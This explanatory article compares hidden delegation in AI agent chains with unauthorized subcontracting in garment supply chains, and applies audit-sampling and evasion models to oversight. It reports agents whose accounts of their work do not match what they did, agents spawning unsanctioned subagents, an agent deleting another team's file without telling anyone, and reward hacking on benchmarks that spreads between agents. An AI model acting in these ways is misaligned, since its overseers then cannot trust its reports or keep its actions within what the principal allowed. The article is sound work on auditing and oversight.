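# Auditing hidden delegation among AI agents: what manufacturing supply chains show

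## How agents pass work on, and how a handoff becomes hidden

An AI agent working for a person or organisation delegates when it gives part of its task to another system, company or person. This is common in software that runs on large language models, and it creates an accountability problem because whoever ordered the work may never learn who did it. Manufacturers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A clothing brand orders from one factory, which sends part of the order to another, and the brand's inspectors visit only the one they know about. Buyers and auditors have developed methods for finding such transfers, and some of these methods have counterparts in software.

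An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a database connection. At each step the model can use only what is in its context window, a limited stretch of text containing its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier actions. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands parts of it to other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes subagents as having their own context window, tools and instructions, under a coordinator. The principal is the person or organisation that the agents work for and that must answer for their work. A deployer is an organisation that runs an agent and holds the cryptographic keys that sign its messages.

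A handoff is a transfer of work from one party to the next. The handoffs between the principal and whoever did the work make up the delegation chain, which often branches. Delegation is hidden when nobody told the principal about a handoff and the records the principal receives do not show it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into pieces. The paper connects delegation to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone hands a task to a party with different motives, and that party withholds information or serves its own ends. It says that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda. Delegation can still be hidden without one, because the companies that run the agents have ordinary commercial reasons to pass work to whoever does it more cheaply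 and not to mention it.

### An insurer, two vendors and a model

Suppose an insurer hires vendor A, whose agent is to summarise 1,000 claims. The insurer's list of companies and models that may handle its customers' data includes A and a translation company, B. Of the 1,000 claims, 300 are in languages that A's agent handles badly, so A's orchestrator passes them to B's agent. B can translate only 220 that day, so it sends the other 80 to model C, which a fourth company runs and which is not on the list. B returns all 300 translations to A, and A sends the insurer one file containing 1,000 summaries.

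In manufacturing terms, the insurer is the buyer. Vendor A is the direct, or tier-one, supplier that took the order, and B is its tier-two subcontractor. Model C is like a workshop that takes the subcontractor's overflow without the buyer's consent. In manufacturing this is unauthorized subcontracting, which researchers have studied using apparel order records. C's operator may not know that an insurer is involved, but a claimant or regulator will still go to the insurer if a summary is wrong.

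### What passes in one handoff

The handoff from A to B starts with an instruction. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic engineering post, lists what a subagent needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to the task. In that system, vague instructions led to duplicated work and missed coverage. Vague instructions also leave out the principal's conditions. If the insurer told A to keep medical details within the approved companies, and A's instruction to B covers only language and length, B's agent has no such rule to follow. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to get worse as chains lengthen. Current models comply with any request that does not trigger a hard safety rule, so small departures from the original intent can pass from A to B to C, with each agent forwarding them without question.

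The instruction comes with permissions. A's orchestrator, or the people who configured it, decide which files, tools and accounts B's agent may use, and B then decides what C may use.

The parent also chooses how much context to pass on, and usually passes on little. *Subagents 入門* (Jasper, 2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's course about subagents in its coding tool Claude Code, explains that a subagent there starts mainly with a system prompt that sets its role and a task description that the parent wrote. The subagent works in its own context window and returns a summary, and the system then discards the rest of its conversation. For example, an agent might read 15 files and run several searches to find out which service in an unfamiliar code base handles refunds. If a subagent does this work, the parent's context window receives only the answer. The drawback, according to Jasper, is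 that the user can no longer see how the subagent reached its conclusion.

The last step is reporting back up the chain. A's orchestrator incorporates B's translations into its own summaries and, if A has asked for one, writes an account of the job. The insurer learns about C only if B names C to A and A passes the name on. If B doesn't name C, A's agent can report truthfully on everything it received and still give an incomplete account.

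This narrow exchange also works best. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers. So builders have a good engineering reason to prefer handoffs in which the parent sees very little of how the subagent did the work.

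### Three ways a handoff drops out of sight

Within one system, a handoff becomes hidden when only the parent agent's summary is kept. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani describes a parent agent that gives a "feature lead" a brief, such as building a search feature. The feature lead splits the brief among its own subagents for data, logic and interfaces, and the parent never sees those details. Osmani compares this to an engineering department, where a vice-president does not assign tasks to individual engineers. A handoff can become hidden without anyone intending to conceal it, because discarding a subagent's work saves room in the context window. Anthropic lists disposable context windows as a good reason to use subagents. The deployer can still keep a separate log of what every subagent did. If A keeps such a log and shows it to the insurer, a handoff that A's report left out is undisclosed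 but no longer hidden.

When work passes between companies, the sender can't see how the receiving agent does it. Agents from different firms can communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard. The project's own description, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, lists as a feature that agents can work together without exposing their internal state, memory or tools. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this opacity as a benefit because it protects private data and intellectual property. But it also limits what the insurer can see. If A's agent reaches B's agent this way, A sends documents and gets translations back, and nothing in the design requires B to reveal whether its own model or model C produced them. A would have to rely on its contract with B, or on B's willingness to tell.

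Companies can disclose a change of model. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes classifiers that look for potential misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When one triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the product informs the user. B's switch to C is technically similar, but B sends no notice and C belongs to someone else.

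In the remaining route, the agent delegates outside the recorded channel. A's log may cover every call to an approved service and still miss a job that the agent placed through a web form, or an email in which it hired a freelance translator. Tomašev and colleagues list AI to human as one of the basic cases of delegation, alongside human to AI and AI to AI. Their present-day examples are ride-hailing and logistics, where software already allocates tasks to workers and sets their targets. These arrangements are open, so they show that software can direct human labour, but not how often an agent does so without disclosing it. A deployer can largely close this route by cutting off the agent's network access, but an agent that has to write to claimants or look up hospital records needs some of that access.

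### Undisclosed, unauthorized and harmful

These three words are easy to confuse because all of them apply in the worst cases. The insurer's claims can provide an example of each one applying alone.

Suppose A's orchestrator divides the English-language claims among twenty subagents, all running a model that the insurer has approved. The contract allows this and the summaries are accurate, but A does not mention it. That delegation is undisclosed, but it is authorized and harmless. Now suppose B states in its cover note that it sent 80 claims to C. The translations are good and C's operator keeps no copies, but C is not on the list, so the delegation is unauthorized even though it is disclosed and harmless. Finally, suppose C is not involved and B does all 300 translations with the insurer's knowledge and consent, but B's agent drops a "not" from a medical report. The insurer refuses a valid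 claim as a result, so the delegation does harm even though it is disclosed and authorized.

An auditor needs different evidence for each. To find undisclosed handoffs, the auditor needs a record of who did what. To call a handoff unauthorized, the auditor also needs to know what the principal permitted, which may be vague in many contracts. Checking the quality of the summaries would catch the missing "not", but it wouldn't reveal a privacy harm if C's operator returned perfect translations and kept 80 people's medical histories.

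### Where agents differ from factories

An agent's work consists of text and commands, so a deployer can log all of it, whereas a factory owner can't record every seam. An auditor can also give the same model the same 80 claims again and compare the results, although a language model's output usually varies somewhat between runs. But agent pipelines are harder to audit in other ways, because they have no building to visit and no workers to interview. An orchestrator can also start a subagent in seconds and shut it down before anyone asks about it, while a workshop takes weeks or months to set up.

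Copies of a model also resemble one another far more than factories do. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time picked the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. When one subagent makes a bad decision, others running on the same model are likely to make it too, so checking a few of them may reveal more than visiting a few factories would. That holds only if the auditor knows which model did the work.

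### How large agent teams have become

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early demonstration by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, in which 16 agents produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. By August 2026 Anthropic was testing a team of 45 agents on finding software vulnerabilities, and teams of up to 80 on building a computer game.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, with one lead and 999 helpers. The team reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, a job that in September had taken dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the agents claimed tasks and logged finished work in a shared database. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a virtual machine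 cut off from the internet. A classifier had to check every command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed everything the team did.

So complete oversight of 1,000 agents is technically possible, at least where one company owns the model, the machines and the database. The insurer's chain runs through several companies, and none of them holds all the records. Tomašev and colleagues point out that work that is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof, can be delegated without trust. A proof that passes the checker is correct whichever agent wrote it. A claim summary has no such checker, and it also matters to the insurer who read the file.

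Teams can also form chains of command that nobody designed. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) put 50 agents into Minecraft for three hours with the goal of building a thriving civilization. The agents exchanged about 5,900 messages. The one that happened to be listed first in the directory became the de facto leader, and others asked it for approval. An auditor who saw only the original set-up would not have found this hierarchy.

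These are experiments, and everyday business use may be more modest. Anthropic reports that several enterprise customers merged subagents back into one main agent and frequently got higher quality, often at lower cost and with less delay. Merging them shortens the chain inside a vendor but doesn't prevent that vendor from calling another.

### What users have noticed

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how delegation goes wrong for the people who use agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find those that described an agent departing from its user's expectations. The model found 6,623 such failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. One category, "unsanctioned delegation", accounts for 42 failures, or 0.6 per cent. It covers agents that start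 unnecessary subagents, start more subagents than the user allowed, or give a subagent wider permissions than the user granted.

The category is about permission, and some of the delegation in it was visible to the user. In one scenario that the researchers derived from the posts, a user asks a coding assistant to tidy a small script. The assistant announces a "discovery worker", which triggers a "planning worker", which writes a long design document that nobody wanted. The user sees all of this, including the jump in the usage bill. A much larger category may matter more for hidden handoffs. In 679 cases (10.3 per cent), the agent's report of its work did not match what it did. A principal who learns about subagents only from the parent agent's summary depends on that kind of self-report.

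The 42 cases are a poor guide to how often unsanctioned delegation happens. The classifier favoured precision and missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the share who had encountered each kind of failure bore no relation to how often it came up on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). The failures that respondents rated most severe tended to be the ones they rated hardest to notice (correlation −0.61), and unsanctioned delegation was among these. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so its exact position is uncertain. The Reddit count is even less informative about hidden delegation, because users cannot post about a handoff they never learned of.

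## Which suppliers subcontract without permission, and how well it can be predicted

Some clothing brands have learned of hidden subcontracting only after a disaster. In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment workshops, collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Many of the brands whose clothes were made there said they hadn't known. A few months earlier, a fire at the Tazreen Fashion factory near Dhaka had killed more than 100 workers. Goods for a large US retailer were found there, although the retailer's order had gone to a different, authorized factory.

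Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021), in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, ask whether brands could have predicted transfers like these. Their follow-up article, *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), names Benetton and Primark among the brands with production at Rana Plaza.

### How an intermediary came to count hidden subcontracting

The researchers got their data from a company they call M., an intermediary in Asia that places brands' orders with factories and supervises production. M. keeps a list of authorized factories, all of which have passed a building inspection. Brands generally let their suppliers subcontract if the supplier tells them through M., but in practice suppliers told the brands only when the subcontractor was on the list. The study counts an order as unauthorized subcontracting if the supplier sent it to a factory off the list without informing the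 buyer.

M.'s inspectors also visit every order during production to check whether the garments match the specification. When a supplier had sent an order elsewhere, it told the inspector where to go. This was routine before Rana Plaza, but one of M.'s business lines started recording which orders were at unlisted factories only after the collapse. M. did not tell the suppliers about the new records or penalise anyone.

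The suppliers therefore had no new reason to lie, which makes the figures more believable than survey answers. The arrangement also shows that a handoff can stay hidden simply because nobody records it and passes the information on. Inspectors working for the brands' own intermediary were visiting the unlisted factories, and the brands still didn't know.

The records cover 32,477 orders that 30 buyers placed with 226 factories, for delivery between October 2013 and May 2014. Most were for mass-market clothes for lesser-known North American brands. The factories subcontracted ("diverted") 36.4% of these orders without authorization.

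### Most factories never do it, and a few always do

Factories varied widely around this average. Of the 226, 128 never diverted an order, 72 diverted some of their orders, and 26 diverted all of them. The 72 that diverted some sent out 51.7% of their combined orders.

Industry insiders told the researchers that some of the constant diverters were "mock factories", which pass buyers' audits but make nothing and send all their orders to unapproved factories. The follow-up article advises buyers to drop them. That is sensible but would leave most of the problem in place, because the 26 constant diverters handled only 6.4% of all orders and about 18% of the diverted ones. The other 82% came from the mixed factories, which did much of their work themselves.

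The split between "never" and "always" is probably somewhat exaggerated, because factories with few orders are more likely to end up at one extreme. Factories that never diverted an order delivered about 90 on average, those that always diverted delivered about 80, and the mixed ones delivered about 260. At least one factory in the data delivered a single order, so its diversion rate could only be 0% or 100%.

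Diversion rates also varied widely by country. Factories in Vietnam, Cambodia and China diverted about half of their orders, while those in Bangladesh diverted 0.15%, contrary to what the news coverage might suggest. The scrutiny that followed Rana Plaza may explain the low rate in Bangladesh, and Caro and colleagues think the scrutiny also makes their overall estimates conservative.

### What makes a factory divert a particular order

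To separate the effect of the order from the habits of the factory, the researchers fitted a linear model:

chance that the factory diverts order *j* = α × (1 if it diverted order *j* − 1, otherwise 0) + β × (features of order *j*) + a constant for that factory

Each factory's constant accounts for its usual level of diversion, so α measures only what the previous order adds. Ordinary regression gives biased estimates when a model includes both this constant and the previous outcome. The researchers therefore used the Arellano–Bond estimator, which analyzes changes from one order to the next and corrects the bias using data from two orders back.

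The estimate of α was about 0.31, meaning that a factory that had just diverted an order was about 31 percentage points more likely to divert the next one than if it had kept that order in-house. This was the largest effect in the study, and it is nearly as large as the average diversion rate of 36%.

There are two plausible explanations for why a factory that subcontracts one order is more likely to subcontract the next. The factory may be overloaded, and if it has more work than it can handle when one order arrives, it probably still does when the next one arrives. Or managers may decide on several orders together, since it makes little sense to produce the same shirt in two places because the colours differ. The follow-up article favours the first explanation, and a preliminary analysis found a stronger pattern at busier factories. But the original paper says that the data can't settle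 the cause.

Price had a smaller effect. When a buyer paid 25% less than the factory's usual price for that kind of garment, the chance of diversion rose by about 3.3 percentage points.

Factories diverted 38% of orders with a lead time (the time from order to delivery date) of more than two months, compared with 24% of rush orders, the opposite of what one might expect. Caro and colleagues suggest that long lead times are typical of plain items, which small informal workshops can make, whereas rush orders are more often fashion items that need better equipment and skills. They also mention that managers may forget about orders placed long ago until the deadline approaches.

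Orders from major brands, which the study defines as those with their own shops and website, were about 8 percentage points less likely to be diverted. The raw gap is much wider (5.9% of major brands' orders were diverted, against 37.1% of other orders), partly because about half of the major brands' orders went to factories that never diverted anything. Major brands placed only 2.2% of the orders in the data.

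The researchers also expected factories to pass on work outside their speciality, such as trousers at a factory that mostly makes sweaters. They found no such effect on individual orders, but their follow-up article reports that factories making more than four categories of clothing divert more than average. These findings can both be true if a supplier that makes many kinds of clothing is more inclined to use subcontractors but doesn't choose which orders to send them by type of garment.

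### Predicting the next diverted order

Explaining past orders is easier than predicting future ones, so Caro and colleagues also tested their models on unseen orders. They fitted each model to the earliest 20% of orders by delivery date and used it to predict the rest, then repeated this with the earliest 40%, 60% and 80%. The ranges below cover all four versions.

| Information in the model | Correct predictions | Diverted orders missed | In-house orders wrongly flagged |
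|---|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "not diverted") | 48–62% | 100% | 0% |
| Features of the order | 51–67% | 68–79% | 5–18% |
| Features of the order and identity of the factory | 82–85% | 8–30% | 8–28% |
| Features of the order and whether the factory diverted its previous one | 92–94% | 8–9% | 5–8% |

An order's features, such as its price, lead time, size and garment type, barely help predict unauthorized subcontracting on their own. A model that uses only these features is just 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate than assuming that no order is subcontracted without permission. Adding the factory's identity makes the model far more accurate.

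Differences between factories explain much of this. About 42% of the orders went to factories that either always or never diverted during the eight months, so no feature of the order affected whether those factories diverted it. At the other factories, a low price or a long lead time changed the probability of diversion by a few percentage points, while whether the previous order had been diverted changed it by 31.

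The 82–85% figure is a better guide than the 92–94% figure to what a buyer could achieve with a few months of past records. The higher figure depends on knowing whether a factory diverted its previous order. To know that, a buyer needs someone to check every order, and a buyer who can do that has less need of predictions. The paper also doesn't show how much the model improves on predicting the same as last time, because it compares its models only with random guessing and with always predicting "not diverted".

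For new suppliers, which have no record, the researchers built a model that uses the factory's country, capacity, number of product categories, number of buyers and share of major-brand orders. Its predictions of whether a factory would ever divert an order were correct for 63–80% of factories, depending on which ones the researchers held back for testing. Assuming that no factory ever diverts an order would be correct for about 57%. Each test involved only about 56 factories, so these estimates are rough.

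Caro and colleagues argue that brands could not claim ignorance, because buyers could have foreseen what would happen to at least four in five orders. That is a fair claim about M., which had the records. But a brand that dealt only with M. would have known just its own prices and lead times, which predict very little, and would have had to ask M. for the rest.

The evidence has other limits. The data come from one business line of one intermediary and exclude the factories' other customers. They cover eight months, which is too short to account for seasons, and this matters because the rate of diversion rose to about half of all orders towards the end. The estimated effects come from observing orders rather than from an experiment, so they may partly reflect something the researchers couldn't measure. The records also don't identify the subcontractors, some of which may have been safe. According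 to the follow-up article, many unlisted factories in China were safer than the average Bangladeshi workshop but lacked the resources to get through the approval process. Finally, the suppliers were open with inspectors when they had nothing to lose by it. If buyers start to drop suppliers because of such records, suppliers will have a reason to hide their subcontracting.

### How many orders an inspector has to check

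A buyer without past records can check a sample of orders. Suppose that a supplier diverts a share *p* of its orders, and that an inspector checks *n* of them, chosen independently. Suppose also that the checks are perfect, so an inspector who looks at a diverted order always recognises it. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a supplier diverts 51.7% of its orders, as the mixed factories do taken together, five checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one diverted order. If a supplier diverts 1%, five checks have a 5% chance, and the inspector needs 299 checks to reach 95%.

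Five clean checks are therefore weak evidence of honesty. At 95% confidence, they rule out only that the supplier diverts more than about 45% of its orders. If an inspector recognises a diverted order only half the time, 598 checks are needed instead of 299.

Factories may not have that many orders. The average factory in the study delivered 143 in eight months. If it had diverted only one, an inspector would have had to check 136 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is good at exposing suppliers that routinely divert orders, but to catch a rare diversion the buyer has to check nearly every order.

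Checking several orders in a row reveals less than the formula assumes, because a supplier that keeps one order in-house is more likely to keep the next one in-house too. If an order is 31 percentage points more likely to be in-house after an in-house order than after a diverted one, five consecutive checks catch the supplier that diverts 51.7% of its orders about 92% of the time, down from 97%. For the supplier that diverts 1%, the number of consecutive checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it rises from 299 to 433.

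An inspector can avoid this loss by choosing orders at random from the whole period instead of checking whatever is in production during one visit. Because diverted orders tend to come in runs, once the inspector has found one, the orders just before and after it are the best place to look for more.

### What carries over to AI agents

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often AI agents, or the companies that run them, conceal a handoff from the principal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, gives counts for unauthorized access and unauthorized communication, but not for undisclosed delegation. It is therefore unknown whether agent vendors divide into those that never conceal handoffs and those that always do.

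Researchers have, however, counted how often agents delegate openly and with permission. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tests agents on accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 12–13%. The models that delegated most were not the ones that gained most from the software that let them delegate, so the paper attributes heavy delegation to the model's preference.

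*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety among agents asked to review sets of files. Each set fit into one model's context window, so no agent needed help. GLM-5.3 still used subagents in 74 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 61.

As with factories, whether a job is delegated depends heavily on who is given it. But a model's habits may be less stable than a factory's. Claude Fable 5 delegated in only 44 of 100 file reviews, about half its rate on the accounting tasks. Claude Opus 5 seemed not to delegate unless the user asked. A bug report that Smyth and colleagues cite attributes this to an instruction that Claude Code gives only to that model. If that is right, changing one line in the surrounding software could make a vendor's past record a poor guide to its future behaviour.

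Unlike open delegation, which is a matter of working style, unauthorized subcontracting breaks a rule. The nearest data on rule-breaking come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

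None of these scenarios measures delegation, and an agent that games a scoring system might never send work to an unlisted company. But the results do suggest that a principal should keep records by model version as well as by vendor, since Google's models appear both near the top of the ranking and at the bottom. The exact rates are uncertain; for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

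Differences between leading models may also be smaller than Gray Swan's extremes suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If vendors' rates of unauthorized delegation were that close, knowing the vendor would help predict it much less than knowing the factory did in the apparel study.

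The factories' tendency to repeat their behaviour from one order to the next has a partial parallel among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which some agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and were then given a new problem. Of these agents, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Because this was an experiment, it is better evidence of cause than the apparel data. But it tested how agents respond to what others have done, whereas the factories were repeating their own behaviour. An agent that starts each job with an empty context window has no previous job to repeat, unless its deployer gives it a memory or a shared log.

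Overflow could still divert many jobs in a row, because it depends on the vendor's capacity and not on the agent's memory. In the insurer's case, translation company B sent 80 claims to the unlisted model C because B had reached its daily limit. Those claims would probably be consecutive in B's queue, so the insurer could miss all of them by checking a single batch from the morning.

The sampling formula applies to agents whether or not they resemble factories. The 80 claims are 8% of the 1,000 the insurer sent out. A random sample of five claims would include at least one of the 80 34% of the time, and a sample of 36 would do so 95% of the time. Tracing 36 claims is far less work than visiting 36 workshops, if B has kept a record of which model translated each claim and is willing to show it.

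## When audits and penalties produce hiding instead of compliance

Whether a supplier will show its records depends partly on what happens to suppliers that do. A supplier facing an audit can spend money on meeting the buyer's standards or on passing the audit without meeting them. The second is known as hiding effort. When Quaker Pet Group, one of Walmart's largest suppliers, realised that one of its own suppliers would fail Walmart's workplace inspections, it could have switched to a compliant supplier that charged more. Instead, it falsified its order forms to show that the goods came from a Walmart-certified factory, according to *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024).

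Terry Taylor, who studies the economics of operations at the University of California, Berkeley, gives other examples in a summary on Newswise. Some factories use software that produces two sets of reports, run wastewater through hidden pipes, or coach workers before interviews.

### How more auditing can make a supplier less careful

Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, which appeared in its final form in 2016, built a model of this choice. The supplier chooses its level of care, *r*, which is the probability that its factory is safe. It also chooses how much to hide, *h*, which is the probability that hiding defeats an audit that would otherwise have found the danger. The buyer chooses its audit effort, *a*, which is the probability that an audit exposes an unsafe factory that hides nothing. The supplier fails only if the factory is unsafe, the audit is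 good enough and the hiding doesn't work, so the chance of failing is:

*a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)

A supplier that fails loses its margin on the order, *m*. The full model also includes what an accident would cost the supplier itself, but the main result is easier to see without it. If care costs R(*r*) and hiding costs H(*h*), the supplier's expected profit is:

*m*[1 − *a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)] − R(*r*) − H(*h*)

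The supplier does more of each until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing R′ and H′ for the cost of a little more care and a little more hiding, this gives two conditions:

R′(*r*) = *ma*(1 − *h*)

H′(*h*) = *ma*(1 − *r*)

In the model, a supplier benefits from care only to the extent that an unsafe factory would get caught, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *h*), so a supplier that is good at hiding has less reason to be careful. Being careful also reduces the reason to hide, because hiding helps only to the extent that there is likely to be something to hide.

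Now suppose the buyer audits a little more. The direct effect is to raise the chance of catching an unsafe factory, but the supplier responds by hiding more, which lowers it. To see which effect wins, take the point where care has stopped rising and has not yet started to fall. If *a* goes up by a small amount Δ, the second condition implies that *h* goes up by *m*(1 − *r*)Δ/H″(*h*), where H″ measures how quickly extra hiding gets more expensive. The chance of catching an unsafe factory then changes by:

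(1 − *h*)Δ − *am*(1 − *r*)Δ/H″(*h*)

The second condition also says that *am*(1 − *r*) equals H′(*h*). Substituting this in, care falls as auditing rises whenever:

H′(*h*) > (1 − *h*)H″(*h*)

Plambeck and Taylor call this the backfiring condition. If the cost of hiding is quadratic, H(*h*) = *kh*², the condition becomes 2*kh* > 2*k*(1 − *h*), or *h* > ½. More auditing then makes the supplier less careful once its hiding works more than half the time. The threshold depends on the shape of the cost curve. It is two thirds if the cost rises with the cube of *h* and one third if it rises with the power 1.5, so auditing backfires at a lower *h* when the cost climbs less steeply as the supplier hides more.

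Take a margin of 10, a cost of care of 10*r*² and a cost of hiding of 6*h*². The two conditions become *r* = *a*(1 − *h*)/2 and *h* = 5*a*(1 − *r*)/6, and solving them gives the following:

| Audit effort *a* | Care *r* | Hiding *h* | Chance of catching an unsafe factory | Chance that the supplier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.153 | 17% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 0.349 | 33% | 73% |
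| 0.8 | 0.182 | 0.545 | 36% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0.143 | 0.714 | 29% | 76% |

Hiding reaches one half when *a* is about 0.74. Care peaks there at about 0.184 and then falls. A supplier under the most thorough audit possible is less careful than one under an audit half as thorough. These numbers are invented, so they show only that the effect can occur. The last column shows how judging an audit programme by its pass rate can mislead, because more suppliers pass and fewer factories are safe as *a* rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

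The example also helps to explain some of Plambeck and Taylor's stranger advice. They suggest that a buyer might do better by committing in advance to a low level of auditing, which here means stopping at 0.74. They also suggest squeezing the supplier's margin, because a supplier with less to lose spends less on hiding. In this simplified version *m* and *a* matter only through their product, so cutting the margin from 10 to 8 under a full audit has the same effect as cutting the audit to 0.8, and care rises from 0.143 to 0.182. Low prices may do other damage, though, since factories in the apparel records were somewhat more likely to divert orders that paid badly.

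Making hiding more expensive works much better in this example. Doubling the cost of hiding to 12*h*² raises care under a full audit to 0.368, twice the most the buyer could get before at any level of auditing. This fits Taylor's proposals on Newswise, which include hotlines for workers to report hazards. Hiding costs a factory more when it has to silence every worker with a phone than when it has to prepare a few for interviews. Taylor also proposes helping suppliers with training and production scheduling, which makes care cheaper.

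### Why punishing deception can fail too

In an example from Plambeck and Taylor, dropping any supplier caught hiding makes things worse, even though it is the obvious way to discourage hiding. The supplier would itself bear a large cost in an accident, and hiding is so easy that it succeeds 93% of the time. The buyer audits very little (*a* = 0.041), and the supplier's level of care is 0.100.

The buyer then starts dropping suppliers it catches hiding, which it does with probability *h*/10. Hiding falls to 0.712. Audits are now worth more, so the buyer quadruples its auditing effort to 0.163, but care falls to 0.095 and the buyer's expected profit falls from 0.502 to 0.431.

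The supplier takes less care because it was careful mainly out of fear of an accident, and the audit added little to that. Under the new rule, it has a 7% chance of losing the order for hiding, whether or not its factory is safe, and if it loses the order, it won't have an accident to pay for. This weakens its reason for care more than the extra auditing strengthens it. The buyer ends up with four times the audit effort and slightly less safety.

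Fining suppliers for the harm itself can also fail, because the buyer may respond by auditing less. In another of Plambeck and Taylor's examples, where the supplier hides almost nothing, a fine payable to the buyer means the buyer has less to lose from an accident. The buyer cuts its audit effort from 0.62 to 0.38, and the supplier's care falls from 0.36 to 0.28. The results in both examples depend on the numbers chosen, and neither shows how often real penalties backfire.

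The model also covers unauthorized subcontracting. Plambeck and Taylor point out that a buyer who pays to make a supplier's factory safe can still be exposed, because the supplier may send some of the work elsewhere. Here *r* is the effort to keep the order in the approved factory, and *h* is the effort to disguise a transfer. If suppliers are already good at disguising transfers, more checks lead to better disguises and more transfers. Quaker Pet Group's falsified forms are an example of this kind of hiding effort.

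### Paying part of the cost for those who report

Wang and colleagues study a different situation, in which something goes wrong at a random time and only the supplier knows. The buyer can audit at a cost, and the supplier can pay to evade the audit. The researchers search a very wide range of audit schedules for the buyer's cheapest policy, and find that it always gets the supplier to report at once. Under this policy, the buyer audits but also pays part of the repair cost when the supplier comes forward.

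If evasion always works, the best policy runs in cycles. A supplier that reports a problem pays a share of the repair cost. This share starts low and rises over time, so suppliers gain nothing by delaying a report. It stops rising when it equals the cost of evading an audit. The buyer then audits after a random wait, chosen so that the supplier can't use the time elapsed to predict the audit. If the audit finds nothing, the supplier's share drops back to its lowest level and the cycle restarts.

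For a buyer, the most useful result is the limit on how much of the repair cost the supplier can be made to bear. A supplier will evade if owning up costs more than evading, so the buyer has to pay a larger share when evasion is cheaper. Wang and colleagues trace this logic to A. S. Malik's 1990 work on law enforcement. They also find that audits on a fixed schedule are best only when evasion is expensive and unreliable and the supplier can't afford the repair alone. As evasion becomes less effective, the best audit frequency first rises and then falls, because audits find little when evasion almost always works, and the threat of a few audits is enough when it almost never does.

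### Buyers who audit together

Suppliers usually have several customers, so one customer's threat to leave may be too weak to matter. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) compares three arrangements for two buyers with the same supplier. The buyers can audit separately, and each drops the supplier only if it fails that buyer's own audit. They can audit jointly, in which case they split the cost and both leave if the supplier fails. Or they can audit separately but share the results, and both leave if the supplier fails either audit.

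Joint audits always produce the most compliance in this model, because each buyer pays half the cost and the supplier risks losing both customers. At the paper's illustrative prices, with an audit-cost parameter of 100 and a compliance-cost parameter of 800, its formulas give a compliance rate of 54% with separate audits, 65% with shared results and 70% with joint audits.

Sharing audit results can reduce compliance if auditing is cheap and compliance is expensive, because each buyer leaves the auditing to the other. But the loss may be small. With an audit-cost parameter of 5 and a compliance-cost parameter of 1,500, compliance is 93% with separate audits and 91% with shared results.

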